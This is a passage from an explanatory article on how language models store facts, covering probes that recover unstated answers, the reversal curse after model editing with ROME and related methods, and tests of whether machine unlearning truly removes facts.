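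The test had about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and added the right answer if it was missing. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine with the same number.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
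|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

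On average, the probe's K was 40 per cent higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but 14 per cent for Llama. For 56 per cent of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. Yet for about 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

### Recognising a supplied answer

This last result compares two different tasks. The model has only the question when it generates an answer, but the probe reads a vector that the network computed after processing both the question and the right answer. As with multiple-choice questions, a link from Volvo Buses to the B58 could help the probe even if the network had no link from the B58 to Volvo Buses.

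Most of the improvement came from supplying the right answer. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2 per cent of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 per cent, and adding the right answer to the choices raised it to 32.0 per cent.

Recognition can't explain everything, however, because the model is also given the candidate answer when it judges whether that answer is correct, and the probe still ranked answers better than those judgements did. The vectors must therefore have contained information that the judgements didn't fully reflect. The probe may also have learned to favour answers the model was likely to give, because the right answers in its training data were the model's own top choices. But that bias would have made the probe less likely to pick an answer the model had failed to produce in 1,000 attempts.

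K is defined as an average over all wordings of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only one wording of each because of the experiment's cost, and they did not reverse the questions. Their study is good evidence that models can hold information they don't state, but it doesn't show that a probe will find a fact regardless of how an auditor asks about it.

A probe could avoid the recognition problem by reading the vector at the end of the question, before the network has seen a candidate. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes similarly identified a person's employer before the biography mentioned it, but they still needed the person's name. Researchers could train a model on invented facts in one order and apply such a probe to the reverse questions. If the probe found the right names for facts it wasn't trained on, the model would have more than a forward link.

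### How an edit rewrites a fact

Model editing changes a fact without retraining the whole network. The best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), whose causal tracing suggested that middle-layer MLPs recall facts as the network processes the subject. ROME changes a single MLP matrix, W, which turns an input vector, called a key, into an output vector, called a value.

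To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME first runs prompts about the tower and averages the key k at the word "Tower". It then searches for a value v that makes the model continue with "Rome", and changes W so that k produces v. Leaving aside a correction for which keys are common in ordinary text, the edit changes the output for any other key j by

(v − Wk) × (k·j) / (k·k).

The fraction is 1 for k itself, so the output becomes exactly v, while the output for a key that hardly overlaps with k hardly changes. Going by the formula, the edit probably won't affect the model's answer to a question about Rome that never mentions the Eiffel Tower. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary training depends on overlap in a similar way.

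Thibodeau found this in *But is it really in Rome* (2022), when he tried such edits by hand, mostly on GPT-2. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome if the prompt named the tower. It wrote about the Colosseum if the prompt was about Rome but didn't name the tower, and it still put the tower in Paris if the prompt was about Paris. He also changed an actress's native language from French to English, but the model still answered French when he identified her by one of her films.

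An edit can also change facts it was not meant to change. Liu and colleagues report that when ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to Britain, the model's answers about his wife and other relationships also shift towards Britain. The edit takes effect at his name, before the network has processed the words that specify the relation.

### Reverse questions after an edit

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured the problem systematically in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, and have since added newer models. One of their edits changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England". They then ask the model what the capital of England is (it should now answer "Paris") and whether the capital of England is Paris (it should now answer "yes"). The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 4,694 edits.

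| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Reverse question | Yes-or-no reverse question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 90.0% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 92.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit, which limits damage to other facts | 98.5% | 91.4% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory | 98.6% | 89.8% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt | 98.0% | 93.5% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

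ROME scored 0.3 per cent on reverse questions with Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, so the failure isn't limited to older models.

The reverse question is a hard test because the researchers kept only edits for which the model already knew the old answer, here London. An edit could create a weak link from England to Paris and the model could still answer London. But most methods that changed the weights did not make the desired answer any more probable, much as Berglund and colleagues found with invented people.

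The yes-or-no scores are harder to interpret. The model answered "no" to all of these questions before editing, so the edits changed something. But the question mentions Paris, which may be enough to trigger the edited link from Paris to England.

Even with the new fact in the prompt, Llama gave the new answer to only about half of the reverse questions. When it failed, it usually gave the old answer. Berglund's GPT-3 models could reverse almost any statement in a prompt, but those statements were about invented people, so no older fact conflicted with them.

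If networks store the two directions of a fact separately, as Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest, an editor may have to write the fact twice. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits each edit to both sides of the statement, because even in a diffusion model, an update fitted to one question may have no effect on the reverse question.

### Edits inside a two-hop question

An edit can also fail when the edited fact is one step in a longer question. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to edit GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021. One example edit places the Burj Khalifa in Spain, so the edited model should answer "Spain" when asked which country contains the world's tallest building. The prompt encouraged the model to answer without writing out its reasoning.

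| Layers edited | New fact is first hop: asked alone | New fact is first hop: two-hop question | New fact is second hop: asked alone | New fact is second hop: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

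These results partly support the third view. As the edit moved to a higher layer, the model got worse at recalling the new fact by itself but better at using it as a second hop. We would expect this if the network does the second lookup only in its upper layers. But placing the fact higher was not enough, since second-hop accuracy with a single edit in those layers never rose above 10 per cent.

Editing six layers raised this figure to 39.8 per cent, but on a separate test the edited model kept the original answer for other subjects only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent after an edit to layer 5 alone. When the edited fact is the second hop, its new object is also the final answer, so a model that tends to say "Spain" whatever the subject would get the two-hop question right without combining any facts.

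This shortcut is common in MQuAKE, the dataset the questions come from. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) found that an edited object was itself the final answer in 1,852 cases in a 3,000-question version of the dataset.

Low two-hop scores may also reflect a model's general difficulty combining facts. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports much lower accuracy on multi-hop questions than on single facts, even for methods that put the new fact in the prompt. Comparing the edited model with one that learned the same fact in pretraining would help isolate the effect of the edit.

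The layer-20 edit also weakens the common inference that if editing a layer changes the model's answer, the old fact was stored in that layer. The edit made the new answer more probable than the old one for 94 per cent of the original prompts, although causal tracing points to earlier layers.

### Networks in which edits carry over

Edits can spread to related facts if a network has learned to reverse facts. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer networks from scratch on text about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the text didn't state who the children's father and mother were, but a network could infer this by reversing "son" and "daughter".

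The outcome depended on weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. With little of it, every network failed. With more, some training runs reached near-perfect accuracy on the missing facts, while others with the same settings still failed. In a successful network, a simple formula could identify which people were related:

score = sᵀMo

Here s and o are the network's vectors for two people, and M is its matrix for a relation such as "husband". Because sᵀMo equals oᵀMᵀs, flipping the matrix across its diagonal gives the inverse relation. The researchers confirmed that the flipped "husband" matrix worked for "wife", so such a network could use one record in both directions.

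They then changed the husbands of married women, one edit at a time. Successful and unsuccessful networks both learned the new husband almost perfectly. The new husband's wife and the children's father usually changed to match in the successful networks, but almost never in the others.

This is the best evidence here that an edit can change a fact itself rather than just one way of reaching it. But the task was unusually tidy. Each family had ten people with a shared surname, so the family and the relation alone narrowed the answer to three people. The other half of the training data also stated every relation, including the inverses. Kim and colleagues have not shown that large pretrained models store facts this way, and results from BAKE, Xu and colleagues' set of tests, suggest that these models mostly don't.

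### Testing whether a fact is gone

Machine unlearning is meant to remove chosen facts from a model while preserving its other abilities. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the target text less probable. In the four-name table used earlier, suppose the model had learned both "Cruise Pfeiffer" and "Pfeiffer Cruise". Gradient ascent on "Cruise Pfeiffer" would change only the Cruise row, so the model would stop naming Cruise's mother but could still name Pfeiffer's son.

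To test for such gaps, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, asked about deleted facts directly and through six kinds of indirect question. They measured forget quality as

1 − accuracy after deletion / accuracy before deletion.

If accuracy falls from 80 to 20 per cent, forget quality is 75 per cent. The table shows four kinds of question for Llama 3.1 8B. A chain question is an ordinary two-hop question. A backward question denies something that follows from the fact and asks what must then be false. An elimination question rules out other possible answers.

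| Deletion method | Direct | Chain | Backward | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 33.3% |
| Negative preference optimization | 71.9% | 60.6% | 26.8% | 31.4% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 63.5% | 27.6% | 34.9% |
| PALU | 21.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% | 78.6% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 10.6% | 81.3% |
| Attention shifting | 5.8% | −16.3% | −43.9% | 71.0% |

Direct questions alone would not show well what some of these methods did. The largest gap was on Qwen3-14B, where PALU scored 80.4 per cent on direct questions and −0.9 per cent on backward ones. Across three models and six methods, forget quality was lower for backward questions than for direct ones in 12 of 18 cases. It was lower for chain questions in 10 of 18, so asking through a second fact did not consistently reveal more.

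Qian and colleagues interpret low scores on indirect questions as leakage of the deleted fact. This interpretation may be too strong, because a model may be able to answer some of these questions without the fact. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of elimination questions before deletion, and a model that never learned the facts could answer 50 per cent by ruling out the alternatives. Even perfect deletion would give a forget quality of 1 − 50/80 = 37.5 per cent, close to the first three scores in that column.

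The negative scores mean that the model answered more questions correctly after deletion than before. Since deletion can't have taught it the facts, the method must have changed how the model responds to questions of that kind. High scores can mislead too, because general damage to the model can also make it fail these questions. In one setting, PALU halved Llama's score on a set of reasoning tasks.

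Two-hop questions are also an imperfect test of deletion because a model can answer one without the deleted fact if it has learned to associate the start of the chain directly with the end. *Breaking Chains* (2024) deleted single facts and then asked 1,036 multi-hop questions, most of which depended on only one deleted fact. Qian and colleagues mention a model that could no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but could still name the continent his country is in. The model may have kept the nationality, or it may only associate Cruise with North America.

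Invented facts would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could teach a model some facts in both orders, delete them using text in only one order, and then ask direct and reverse questions with and without written reasoning. A copy that never saw the facts would show how many questions a model can answer correctly by guesswork or inference. If the model still did better than this copy on reverse questions, the deletion would have removed the facts in only one direction.

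After a company tries to remove someone's home address from a model, the model might refuse or fail to say where the person lives but still give the person's name when given the address.
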